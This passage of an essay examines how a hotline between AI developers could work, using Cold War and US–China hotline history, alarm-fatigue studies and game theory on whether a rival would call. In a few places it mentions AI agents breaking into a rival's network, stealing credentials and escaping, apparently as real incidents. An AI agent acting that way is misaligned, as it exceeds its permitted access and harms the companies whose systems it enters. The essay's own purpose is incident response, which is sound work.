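With two emergencies a year and two false alarms, P is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. If the companies also use the line for routine messages, a company with five rivals that each send it about two a week receives about 500 a year. If they all look like emergencies on arrival, P drops to 0.4%.

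The obvious remedy is to label urgent messages. The person on duty can then leave unlabeled messages until morning, and r includes only the routine messages that someone wrongly labels as urgent. The more often people mislabel routine messages, the less the remedy helps.

| Messages on the line | Real emergencies | Others that look the same | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and false alarms only | 2 | 2 | 50% |
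| 500 routine messages, no labels | 2 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 500 routine messages, 1% wrongly marked urgent | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| 500 routine messages, 20% wrongly marked urgent | 2 | 100 | 2% |

(The last three rows leave out the two false alarms. Counting them would lower the 29% to 22% and barely change the other figures.)

Labels work well if senders use them honestly and carefully, but moderate misuse removes most of the benefit. To keep P at 50%, senders could mislabel only two routine messages out of 500.

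A company that wants a competitor's chief executive to read its complaint today gains by marking it urgent, but the next alert, whoever sends it, will then get a little less attention. Carter did something similar in 1979, when he was unpopular at home and needed to look strong. He assured Brezhnev over the hotline that the Soviet brigade in Cuba was a "genuine and deep concern", though according to Simon and Simon he did not think so in private. An engineer who isn't sure whether a message is urgent will also tend to mark it urgent, because that seems safer.

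A sender can also forget to mark a real alert, which then sits unread among the unmarked messages until morning.

Checking a message can be worthwhile even when P is low. If checking costs C and missing a real emergency costs L, it is worthwhile whenever P is greater than C/L. If a night call costs a company $500 and a late response to a break-in costs it $1 million, C/L is 0.05%, so even the worst line in the table, at 0.4%, is worth answering every time. A perfectly patient recipient would answer all 502 calls a year and catch both emergencies. The case for keeping routine traffic off the line therefore depends on how people behave after the first few dozen false calls.

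### What alarm fatigue adds

Hospitals have the most experience with this problem. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units in one month. The researchers checked over 12,000 of the heart-rhythm alarms by hand and found that nearly nine in ten were false. Staff who work among so many alarms may become slow to respond or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

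For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work. The more alarms needing no action a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. This does not prove that the earlier alarms caused the delay, since a nurse with many alarms may also be busier.

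Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested the effect in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Volunteers worked on another task while true and false alarms went off. About nine in ten responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, so when half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. If the people on a hotline behaved like this, their chance of answering a real emergency would equal P. With two emergencies a year, they would on average answer one a year at a P of 50% and one every 25 years at 2%. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment, but it shows why a number of routine messages that a patient recipient could tolerate might still make the line useless.

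Some professionals handle false alarms better than the volunteers did. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, yet they found little sign that controllers had begun to ignore the true ones. Controllers can easily check a warning because they can see the aircraft on their own screens. A security engineer could similarly check a message that gave a server name and a time.

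The hospital figures also come from a much busier setting, where a nurse may hear more alarms in one shift than a hotline would carry in a year. Two messages per working day is a light load for an engineer on call. Brezhnev's replies are consistent with this, since six messages in four years did not make him less attentive. The research supports keeping routine messages off the line, but nobody has measured how many stray messages it would take to make people less attentive to a hotline.

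Software could quickly increase the number of messages on the line. Developers now monitor their AI agents automatically, and they could easily connect this monitoring to the hotline so that every severe alert went straight to the other companies. A hotline carrying thousands of automated warnings would be much closer to an intensive care unit with its frequent alarms. In the 1970s, the Americans had a person check every message they sent on the Washington-Moscow hotline. Before the Pentagon released a message, the duty officer had to contact the White House and confirm that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it. This could take as little as five minutes for a short message, so a check by one responsible person need not take long.

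### The case for using the line more

The opposing view is that an emergency line nobody uses will fail when it is needed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this point about governments in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, written after American officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk ahead of the Trump–Xi summit that September. On an unused line between companies, as on one between governments, the equipment could break without anyone noticing, and the staff could become unfamiliar with each other and the procedure.

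The Washington–Moscow line failed often enough to make this a serious worry. TIME's *Untangling the Hot Line* reports that static and bad weather sometimes knocked it out, though luckily neither side had anything urgent to send at the time. A manhole fire near Baltimore once cut the cable.

The two governments dealt with this by sending test messages, whose content didn't matter, to show that the line worked and that someone was reading. In 1985, the Pentagon sent one every even hour and Moscow sent one every odd hour, according to the Associated Press' *Hot Line* (1985). By agreement, the operators avoided anything political. The Americans sent the rules of golf and praise of chili, and the Soviets replied with an account of ancient machines for lifting water and a history of Russian hairstyles in the seventeenth century. The obscure subjects gave the translators at the other end some practice.

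Because both sides knew the timetable, a missing message told them that something was wrong. A fault can occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. With hourly tests that is 30 minutes. With monthly tests it is about 15 days. (If only one direction fails, the average was an hour on the 1985 timetable, because each side sent a message only every two hours.)

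| Test interval | Average time a fault goes unnoticed | Share of the year with a hidden fault, at two faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 0.01% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 0.3% |
| Monthly | About 15 days | 8% |

With monthly tests and two faults a year, about one emergency in twelve would come while the line was dead and nobody knew it. With daily tests, a fault would go unnoticed for 12 hours on average, which is nearly as long as OpenAI's agents needed to take over much of Hugging Face's network. Hourly tests cost almost nothing on a channel between computers, so there is little reason to test less often.

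Hourly tests add up to 8,760 messages a year, over seventeen times the 500 that did the damage in the example above. The tests don't do this damage because they don't look like emergencies. They arrive on the hour, they are about golf, and the operators don't pass them on. The r in the formula counts only messages that someone could mistake for an alert, so a line can safely carry many routine messages if recipients can tell them from alerts at a glance.

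The hourly test messages also kept the operators skilled and on good professional terms with their counterparts, according to the Pentagon's paper of about 1977. This was still true decades later. The Moscow Times (2013) quoted Craig Bouma, who ran an American satellite station for the hotline, on the flowery greetings from the Russian side, such as "Dear esteemed colleague, greetings. Welcome to the shift."

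But only the operators got this practice, because the messages never reached the leaders or their advisers. Years of successful tests also failed to show that the line did not reach the White House. A company could easily repeat this mistake if its computers exchanged test messages every hour without error but the engineer on duty did not know what to do with a real one.

### Where states put their routine messages

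Washington and Moscow eventually had so many routine messages to exchange that they built a second line for them. In 1985 William Ury of Harvard was proposing joint crisis centres in both capitals, where military officers and diplomats from the two countries would work together permanently. In September 1987 the governments agreed on a more modest plan, in which each would run its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and the two centres would exchange information about nuclear arsenals. The centres began work on 1 April 1988.

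The centres got their own link, which, according to Crypto Museum, resembled the hotline and at first used the same kind of teleprinters and one-time tapes. In Washington, the State Department runs the centre, while the hotline belongs to the Pentagon. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to send each other technical notices about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory, and they gave this work to the centres as well. AI developers might exchange fairly similar notices. The governments thought the notices worth sending regularly, because one side might otherwise mistake a criminal's software for an attack by the other, but they kept them off the presidents' hotline.

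Routine and urgent messages can share a physical connection as long as different people and machines handle them at the receiving end. The voice link that the presidents use for scheduled calls runs over the same satellite circuits as the hotline. Two companies could get the same result with two addresses on one network, provided that only messages to one of them set off an alarm at night.

India and Pakistan, by contrast, use a military hotline for routine contact. The two armies' directors of military operations, or their staff, normally speak on it once a week about incidents along the disputed border in Kashmir. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, the directors agreed on a ceasefire over the phone. The two countries set up a separate line between their foreign ministries in 2004 to reduce nuclear risks, but Miller notes that others have described it as moribund.

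This is the best evidence for talking regularly, although it does not show that the weekly calls made the difference. The officers have regular business with each other because their soldiers face each other every day, and they command the people who have to stop shooting. The diplomats' line had neither advantage. But the weekly calls clearly did not stop the officers from noticing an unusual one. A call on a Saturday afternoon in the middle of a war is easy to tell apart from the regular Tuesday call, so the routine calls, like the golf rules, add almost nothing to r.

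Miller also describes lines that people use for routine business every day. In 2017, American and Russian officers spoke up to ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. North and South Korea have also used theirs for daily business, except in periods when they refused to talk. The Syrian line could handle that many calls because nearly all of them were about the same subject and the officers who answered did little else. A chief security officer at an AI company could not handle a rival's messages at that pace, because the messages would cover more subjects and the officer would have other duties.

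### A rule for developers

The best rule for AI developers would be to send unscheduled messages on the hotline only in an emergency. Tests and regular calls between the people on duty are useful and do no harm if they happen at fixed times. Developers can share jailbreaks and other safety findings through the Frontier Model Forum. They can normally send a reassurance about a release date by ordinary phone or e-mail, because it is not urgent enough to pass the test of speed that the Americans proposed in 1962.

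The companies would also have to define an emergency more tightly than the superpowers did in 1963, or they will end up with Brzezinski's argument about precedents. The superpowers themselves later showed how. In a protocol of 30 September 1976, they agreed on six short coded messages for the hotline, each tied to a particular event:

- ATOM 111: an accident, an unauthorised act or another unexplained incident that may have set off a nuclear weapon
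- ATOM 222: missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects
- ATOM 333: something is interfering with warning systems or their communications
- ATOM 444: a failed launch has sent an unarmed missile in a direction that the other side could misinterpret
- ATOM 555: an unexplained nuclear incident, in which the sender asks the other side to explain itself
- ATOM 666: an unexplained nuclear incident, in which the sender explains itself

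The codes saved time and made it hard to present a complaint as an emergency. A sender who used ATOM 444 was reporting that a missile had gone astray, which the other side could check, and had to follow up with details. Three of the codes (222, 333 and 555) were requests for clarification, and the recipient then had to urgently send what it knew. The 1963 memorandum did not include this duty.

Developers could start with two codes. One would mean "our agent has got into your systems", and the other "an unknown agent is in our systems; is it yours?" Hugging Face could have used the second in July 2026. A third might cover a theft in progress that could spread to other companies. Anyone who used a code for anything else would be putting a false statement of fact in writing to a competitor, which is riskier than marking a message "urgent".

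The line should have a strict rule about what messages can cover, but not about how sure the sender has to be. An engineer who suspects that an agent has escaped, but can't prove it, should still send the alert. Suppose this raises the number of honest false alarms from two a year to ten. P falls from 50% to 17%, and the people on duty lose a few more nights' sleep, but that is worth accepting to hear about the real emergencies early.

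## What hotlines between states have and have not achieved

Keeping a line free for emergencies is worthwhile only if emergency messages help, and it is hard to show that they have helped between states. Soviet and American leaders used their hotline in eleven known episodes during the Cold War, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Scholars have easy access to the messages from only one of these, the Six-Day War of June 1967, so most of the evidence on how the line performed comes from those six days.

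### Two explanations in 1967

In the Six-Day War, Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States backed Israel, so each superpower feared being drawn into a war with the other. Between 5 and 10 June, the two governments sent 20 messages over the hotline. Nineteen were between the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson. The other was a telegram from the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, which the Americans had already sent by ordinary means. The messages averaged 99 words from Moscow and 167 from Washington.

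Neither Washington nor Moscow used the hotline in the three weeks before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. Johnson and Kosygin wrote to each other in late May, but through diplomatic channels and without result.

The first hotline message was not urgent either. Rusk had cabled the Soviet foreign minister at 5:25 am Washington time on 5 June, and Kosygin's message arrived at 7:59, according to the State Department. Kosygin expressed a general wish to end the fighting and hinted that the Americans should restrain Israel. Simon and Simon point out that ordinary channels would have been fast enough for this message. They suspect that the Soviet leaders drafted it before the war, because it mentions only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. They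 concede that the Soviet leaders may not have known that those two countries had joined the war.

Johnson's answer caused a small misunderstanding. The American operators asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and used it. The Soviet side wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was with Johnson during the crisis, described this in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

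The line was more useful on 6 June, after Egypt accused American planes of joining the Israeli attack and the Soviet press repeated the charge. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson objected that the United States had only pressed for restraint, and added that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. According to Simon and Simon, American diplomats had already made the same complaint to little effect. After Johnson's message, Soviet leaders asked the crews of their own ships in the Mediterranean, who confirmed that no American planes had taken part, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media.

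This comes closer to a fair test of the hotline than anything else in the war, because the Americans sent the same complaint by two routes and only one worked. It isn't a clean test, because the second complaint also came from the president. Moscow's ability to check the facts mattered at least as much. According to a White House memo reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the Soviets were watching the American and British fleets closely. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the Soviet ships had reported, and American diplomats spent days rebutting a charge that Moscow had stopped making.

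On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The Americans did not yet know who had done it, and sent planes from the Sixth Fleet to find out. A Soviet captain might have mistaken American warplanes flying towards Egypt for the intervention that Egypt was alleging. Johnson used the hotline at about 11 am to tell Kosygin what the planes were for. Kosygin acknowledged the message and passed it on to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Thompson thought this was exactly what the hotline was for, and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

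The timing makes the episode look a little less impressive. Washington had first heard of the attack at 9:11, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1967), so nearly two hours passed before anyone told Moscow. By 10:13 the Sixth Fleet was reporting what it had done in response, so the explanation could probably have gone out sooner. The Jewish Virtual Library records that the State Department also telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington at 11:01. He would have had to cable Moscow, which could take hours, whereas Kosygin's reply to the hotline message was back by 12:45, so the hotline probably saved a good part of a day. But the planes turned back at 11:25, so Kosygin would have had only minutes to act on the message if a Soviet commander had misread them.

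### A muddled negotiation and a threat

The hotline was less useful for bargaining. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson proposed that both governments support a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile his ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was worse for the Soviet Union's allies. Thompson recalled that the Americans were surprised and elated, and that they would probably have accepted a resolution that included withdrawal.

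Thompson concluded that "the Russians suffered from a communications problem," which lay between Moscow and its own mission in New York. At one point a deputy foreign minister phoned the mission on an open line to say that new instructions were coming, a step Simon and Simon describe as extraordinary. When Kosygin finally used the hotline that evening, he told Johnson about an agreement that Johnson already knew of. A company could easily have the same problem, for example if its chief executive promised a rival full cooperation while its lawyers were telling staff to say nothing.

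The most dangerous exchange came on the last day. Israel was advancing into Syria, and Kosygin warned that unless it stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm those words were there, which he could not have done with a phone call.

The operators at both ends noted the times, and the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* preserves them.

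| Kosygin's message, 10 June (Washington time) | Sent | Johnson receives it | Johnson's answer goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens military action | 8:48 | 9:05 | 9:39 |
| Denies that Israel has stopped | 9:44 | 10:05 | 10:58 |
| Reports that Moscow has contacted Syria | 11:31 | 11:43 | 11:58 |

Each Soviet message reached Johnson in translation within 12 to 21 minutes. His advisers then discussed whether a polite answer would look like backing down. Johnson still sent calm replies. He said that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and asked Kosygin to press the Syrians to do the same. The United States had no embassy left in Damascus, so only Moscow could press the Syrians quickly.

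Johnson also made a threat of his own, but not over the hotline. Saunders, in *Memorandum for the Record*, describes how defence secretary Robert McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. CIA director Richard Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once, and Johnson told McNamara to go ahead. Two days earlier, Johnson had used the hotline to explain the movements of the same fleet's planes so that they would not alarm Moscow.

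Tension eased later that morning, when the fighting died down. According to Thompson, the most helpful news was a television broadcast from the UN Security Council showing that Israel had accepted the ceasefire terms. Because of the broadcast, Kosygin did not have to rely on Johnson's word about what Israel was doing, which he had good reason to doubt.

Historians disagree about what this exchange shows. Miller thinks the hotline intensified the crisis at this moment. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the messages might have prevented a confrontation. Simon and Simon call Kosygin's ultimatum reckless and credit level-headed Americans. Writing for the History News Network, Gideon Remez argues that the threat worked because it deterred Israel from advancing further. He may be right, but Israel had also taken the ground it wanted by then. If the ultimatum did end the war,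 the hotline helped a threat succeed, which its designers did not intend.

*Call me maybe* (Ruhl, 2023), a report for the charity Founders Pledge, classed 85.7% of the messages in the exchange as crisis management, 4.8% as threats and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. Those percentages correspond to 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21, one more than the usual count. They make the hotline look more reassuring than it was, because the single threat caused the worst morning of the war and many of the 18 messages would have worked as well if sent by diplomatic pouch. Ruhl also warns that a message meant to manage a crisis doesn't necessarily do so.

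### Later wars

In the later messages that are publicly known, leaders mostly applied pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, President Richard Nixon wrote to Moscow that time was "of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". His adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the purpose was "to keep up the pressure", as Miller notes.

Nixon used the hotline again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, according to the Arms Control Association. The gravest Soviet warning of that war came through Ambassador Dobrynin instead. On 24 October, he delivered a letter in Washington in which Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union might have to act alone in the Middle East. That night the Americans put their forces on a higher state of alert, one of the most serious of the Cold War. An ambassador with a telephone was fast enough to deliver a threat with that effect, so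 keeping threats off the hotline would not have prevented such threats.

In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to send Brezhnev a message about Afghanistan that he described as the toughest he sent as president. Soviet troops had already entered the country and killed its leader, Hafizullah Amin. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them in. Carter knew this was false, and the troops stayed for nine years. Both messages arrived promptly but changed nothing, and the hotline achieved no more than a protest through the embassy would have, because there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

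### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. They added video to the second in 2015. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, go through what happened when the Americans tried to reach China in a crisis:

- In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days.
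- In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.
- In 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, neither the defence secretary nor the country's top general could reach his counterpart.

The best-known refusal of a hotline call came in February 2023. Within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that Wei declined the call. The Chinese defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

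It is unclear what the call would have achieved, since the balloon was already in the sea and neither side fired on the other afterwards. The refusal is worrying mainly because it suggests that a call might also be refused after a collision between ships or aircraft, when the next hour might matter.

Freeman and McFarland report several explanations for China's reluctance. One is that Chinese leaders reportedly see hotlines as seatbelts for speeders, which let the Americans operate more dangerously near China's coast because the consequences of an accident seem manageable. Another is that Chinese strategists treat a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which they would lose by offering quick reassurance. A third is that Chinese officials below the top can't speak for the government and may be suspected of foreign influence if they try. Nobody answers until the leadership has agreed on a position,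 which can take days.

The organisational explanation fits the 12 hours in 2001, but not Wei's refusal in 2023, which looks more like a protest because his ministry was able to explain why he would not talk. North Korea has used silence in the same way. It stopped answering South Korea's calls in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not answer again until January 2018.

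China did take a call in the autumn of 2020, after American officials learned that the Chinese military was worried about a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart and reportedly told him, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, counts this among the cases where a hotline appears to have helped.

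As far as anyone knows, the Americans were not planning an attack, so at most Milley's call prevented China from reacting to one it wrongly feared. That would still be an achievement, since hotlines are meant to stop this sort of escalation. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon learned that the Chinese were afraid. Without those contacts, Milley might not have known that he had anything to explain.

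China answered in 2020, when its military wanted information that only the Americans could provide. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 it had a grievance, and taking the call might have looked like forgiveness. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and most of the accounts come from American officials. Still, it predicts China's behaviour better than the idea that Beijing never answers.

Some critics conclude that more lines are pointless. A Pacific Forum commentary (2022) argued that another US–China hotline would create "false hope" of settling disputes faster. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, thinks the two governments need to build trust first and should save the line for true emergencies. Waiting for trust seems too strict a condition, since Washington and Moscow had very little of it when they set up their hotline in 1963. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's more modest proposal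 of a text line on which a junior official can confirm receipt of a message without formally answering it. This would get round the organisational problem but not prevent a deliberate snub, although the caller would at least know that the message had arrived.

### Why the record proves so little

No government has published a full list of hotline messages, and outsiders have often guessed wrong. JTA's *Reader's Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ* (1968) relays an account, based on interviews with participants, that the line was used five times during the Six-Day War, but the declassified file contains 20 messages. As late as 2023, a historian told DW that the leaders had used the ordinary telephone in that war and had never used the telex in an acute crisis.

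Secrecy could distort the record in either direction, because governments may hide their best successes or release the exchanges that make them look wise. One apparent success is the message of 28 December 1984, in which the Soviet Union supposedly warned Washington that a stray missile was flying towards Hamburg. The missile came down in Finland. When Ruhl traced the story, he found that the main scholarly account seemed to rest on a British tabloid.

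Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because leaders use hotlines when things are already bad. The following invented numbers describe 200 crises. A call lowers the chance of fighting by a third in the severe crises and by half in the mild ones.

| | Leaders call | Fighting follows | Leaders don't call | Fighting follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe crises | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
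| 100 mild crises | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

Leaders use the hotline in severe crises, which are more likely to end in war. Someone who saw only the bottom row would therefore wrongly conclude that calling makes war more likely.

Ruhl describes a bias in the other direction. Governments whose relations are improving may both set up a hotline and settle their disputes peacefully, without the first causing the second. The Soviet Union and the United States built theirs soon after badly frightening each other in 1962, and they might have behaved more carefully afterward even without it.

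In some other crises, nobody used an existing hotline. In 1983 the Soviet Union thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be preparation for an attack, and no hotline message about it is known. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which prepared to retaliate. The two countries reportedly did not use their hotline, even though a stray missile is a very clear reason to call. Neither incident led to war, so a hotline call was evidently not essential to avoiding one. But both sides may have been lucky, and we cannot know what difference a call would have made in March 2022.

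Researchers can rerun a game, unlike a real crisis. Ruhl proposes putting teams through a simulated nuclear crisis in which randomly chosen teams would have a working hotline and the rest would have to guess at each other's intentions. He estimates that one such game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000, and he knew of no one who had done it. Players may take risks that a president would not, but random assignment would remove the bias in the table, which archival work cannot do.

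Ruhl's main argument for spending money on hotlines doesn't depend on a good record. He assumes a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and a 20% chance that such a war would grow from one that kills a million people to one that kills a billion. If a hotline sturdy enough to survive the first strikes stopped the growth in one case out of a thousand, the 20% would fall to 19.98%. The expected saving is

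0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million ≈ 2,000 lives a year

The arithmetic is right, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Ruhl says he isn't sure whether hotlines lower the risk of escalation or raise it. If they raised it by the same amount, the line would cause 2,000 deaths a year on average. An argument from enormous stakes justifies research into hotlines more easily than building one. The argument is weaker still for companies, whose accidents have so far been much smaller, although a line between companies would cost much less than one that had to survive a nuclear war.

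### Does delay give people time to think?

A hotline's speed could also be harmful. Miller cites Schelling's warning about the "mischievous influence of haste" and adds that a little vagueness can let a leader back down without losing face. Simon and Simon give an example from 10 June 1967. After Kosygin's threat, a KGB officer in Washington had orders to sound out an American official over lunch on how the United States would react if the Soviet Union intervened. By the time the two men had eaten, the leaders had exchanged six messages and the crisis was nearly over. If the exchange had gone badly, Kosygin would have had to decide what to do without the information his officer had been sent to get.

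The usual reply is that a fast line doesn't force anyone to answer fast, and the timings support it. Johnson took 34 minutes over his answer to the threat and 53 minutes over his next answer. Kosygin took all day to reply on 6 June. The two governments had chosen text partly so that leaders could take time over their answers. A slow channel uses up time the recipient could have spent thinking. Khrushchev's letter took eleven hours to reach the White House in 1962, and Kennedy couldn't consider it until it arrived.

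That reply is right about messages that leave the recipient free to choose when to answer, but it is less convincing about ultimatums. Kosygin could demand that the fighting stop in "the next few hours" only because he knew that Johnson would read the demand within minutes. Over the channels used in 1962, the deadline might have passed before the threat arrived. A fast line therefore makes it possible to set a short deadline, which forces a fast answer. The recipient may also feel hurried without a deadline. Kosygin's second message on 10 June disputed Johnson's first answer, yet it left Moscow only five minutes after that answer had gone out. If the recorded times are correct, Kosygin can hardly have consulted anyone outside the room.

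For some messages between AI developers, waiting has no benefit. If an alert warns that an agent is moving through a company's servers, the recipient should act before discussing what it means, because the agent won't stop in the meantime. A company that receives an accusation of theft, however, should confirm receipt and then take a day or two to investigate. A rule against setting deadlines over the hotline, except for technical steps such as cancelling a password, would keep most of the benefit of speed while preventing developers from abusing it as Kosygin did.

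### When a line seems to help

There is too little evidence to say how often hotlines prevent escalation, but the successes have features that the failures lack. In the clearest successes, the caller explained a particular event before the recipient had acted on its own interpretation, and the recipient either could check the explanation or badly wanted to hear it. That these features matter is a hypothesis based on a few crises between governments. AI developers could test it on their own incidents, which are more frequent than wars and are logged to the second.

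| The line helps if ... | Evidence from states | What should happen between companies if this is true |
|---|---|---|
| the message explains an event that is still under way | *Liberty* in 1967, against Afghanistan in 1979 | Recipients act on alerts about a current break-in, and seldom on complaints about decisions a rival has already carried out |
| the recipient can check it independently | Soviet ships and the American carriers | Alerts that give a server name and a time lead to action sooner than alerts without them |
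| the recipient wants the information | China in 2020, against China in 2023 | Companies answer warnings about their own systems quickly, and accusations slowly or not at all |
| the person on duty may acknowledge it alone | China's 12 hours in 2001 | Companies that require a manager's approval take longer to confirm receipt, especially at night |
| the rest of the organisation keeps up | Fedorenko in New York | Companies whose lawyers and press officers hear of an alert late end up contradicting their own engineers |

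Companies would need to write down these predictions before the line opened, and record failed calls as carefully as successful ones. They should also note when the recipient first heard the same news by another route. Washington called the Soviet chargé about the *Liberty* within about a minute of the hotline message, and the hotline was faster only because the embassy's cable to Moscow was slow. Companies' other channels have no such delay. If an e-mail to the right engineer would have arrived just as soon and received the same attention, the useful part of the arrangement is the list of who is on duty, which the companies could keep without the line.

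## Whether a rival company would call, and be believed

A list of who is on duty is useful only if somebody decides to call, and even then the person who answers may not believe the caller. These problems can occur separately. A company may have a credible warning to give but withhold it because admitting the fault would harm the company, or it may be eager to reassure a rival that has no reason to trust it.

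### When a call is worth what it costs

A company that considers only its own interest will call if

Δp × L > c

where Δp is how much the call lowers the chance of a disaster, L is what the disaster would cost the caller, and c is what the caller loses by calling.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents is inside a rival's network. Warning the rival would lower the chance of serious damage by five percentage points. The damage would cost the developer $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and the call would cost it $80 million, mostly because the rival's sales staff would soon hear about it. (All figures are invented.) The call would save the developer an expected 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, which is less than the call would cost, so the developer stays silent.

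If the damage would cost everyone a total of $3 billion, the call is worth $150 million to society, and the developer should make it. The call's value to society probably exceeds its cost by even more than these figures imply, because part of the $80 million the developer would lose is business that would move to its rival, which is not a loss to society as a whole.

Fairly modest changes would be enough to make the developer call:

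| What changes | Value of the call to the developer | Cost of the call | Does it call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $80 million | No |
| It finds the agent earlier, so Δp is 10% | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |
| It has to pay for more of the damage, so L is $2 billion | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |
| The rival has promised not to use the message commercially, which halves the cost | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
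| Silence has a 50% chance of coming out and costing an extra $100 million | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |

Δp depends mostly on when the warning arrives. A warning that comes after the agent has copied everything prevents very little. Δp also depends on whether anyone at the rival will read the message and believe it. If there is only an even chance of that, Δp is half what it would be if it were certain. A company that expects not to be believed therefore has less reason to call.

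L is the caller's own share of the loss, so it is small when most of the harm falls on others. It grows if the public and Congress blame the whole industry for one company's accident. Besides lost business, c includes legal risks, since a call might create liability or raise antitrust questions. But c includes only what the call adds, so if the victim is going to trace the attack to the caller within a week anyway, the resulting embarrassment doesn't count.

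The last row of the table may matter most in practice. Hugging Face was already investigating when OpenAI found the stolen credentials, so staying silent would have been risky and inconvenient. OpenAI got in touch the same day. If Huxiu's account of the RubyGems uploads is right, OpenAI's incentives were different in that case, because nobody outside the company had yet connected the uploads to it.

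But the decision to call depends on employees with their own incentives. The engineer who finds the agent may worry about being blamed, and the lawyer who approves the message will be criticized if the call leads to a lawsuit but get no credit if it prevents a disaster. Both will tend to overestimate c. Giving the person on duty advance permission to send certain alerts would remove the need for most of these judgements.

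A company that would never slow down alone might still call a rival to warn it about a stray agent. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Slowing down could delay a company's progress by months, but a warning about a stray agent would delay it far less.

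### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Such statements can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a recipient can learn from a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the recipient's.

Suppose a company will release its next model within the next 20 weeks, and its rival considers every date equally likely. The rival wants to plan its own tests around the true date. The company wants the rival to plan for a date two weeks later, because a rival that feels less rushed will take longer to release its own model. If the rival believed exact dates, the company would add two weeks to every date it gave. The rival knows this, so it would not believe an exact date.

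A vaguer message can still work. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the company can credibly say either "less than six weeks" or "more than six weeks". The rival plans for the middle of the range, which is 3 weeks in the first case and 13 in the second. A company with exactly six weeks to go would like the rival to plan for eight, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. With less time left it prefers the first message and with more time the second, so it tells the truth either way. (This assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the error.)

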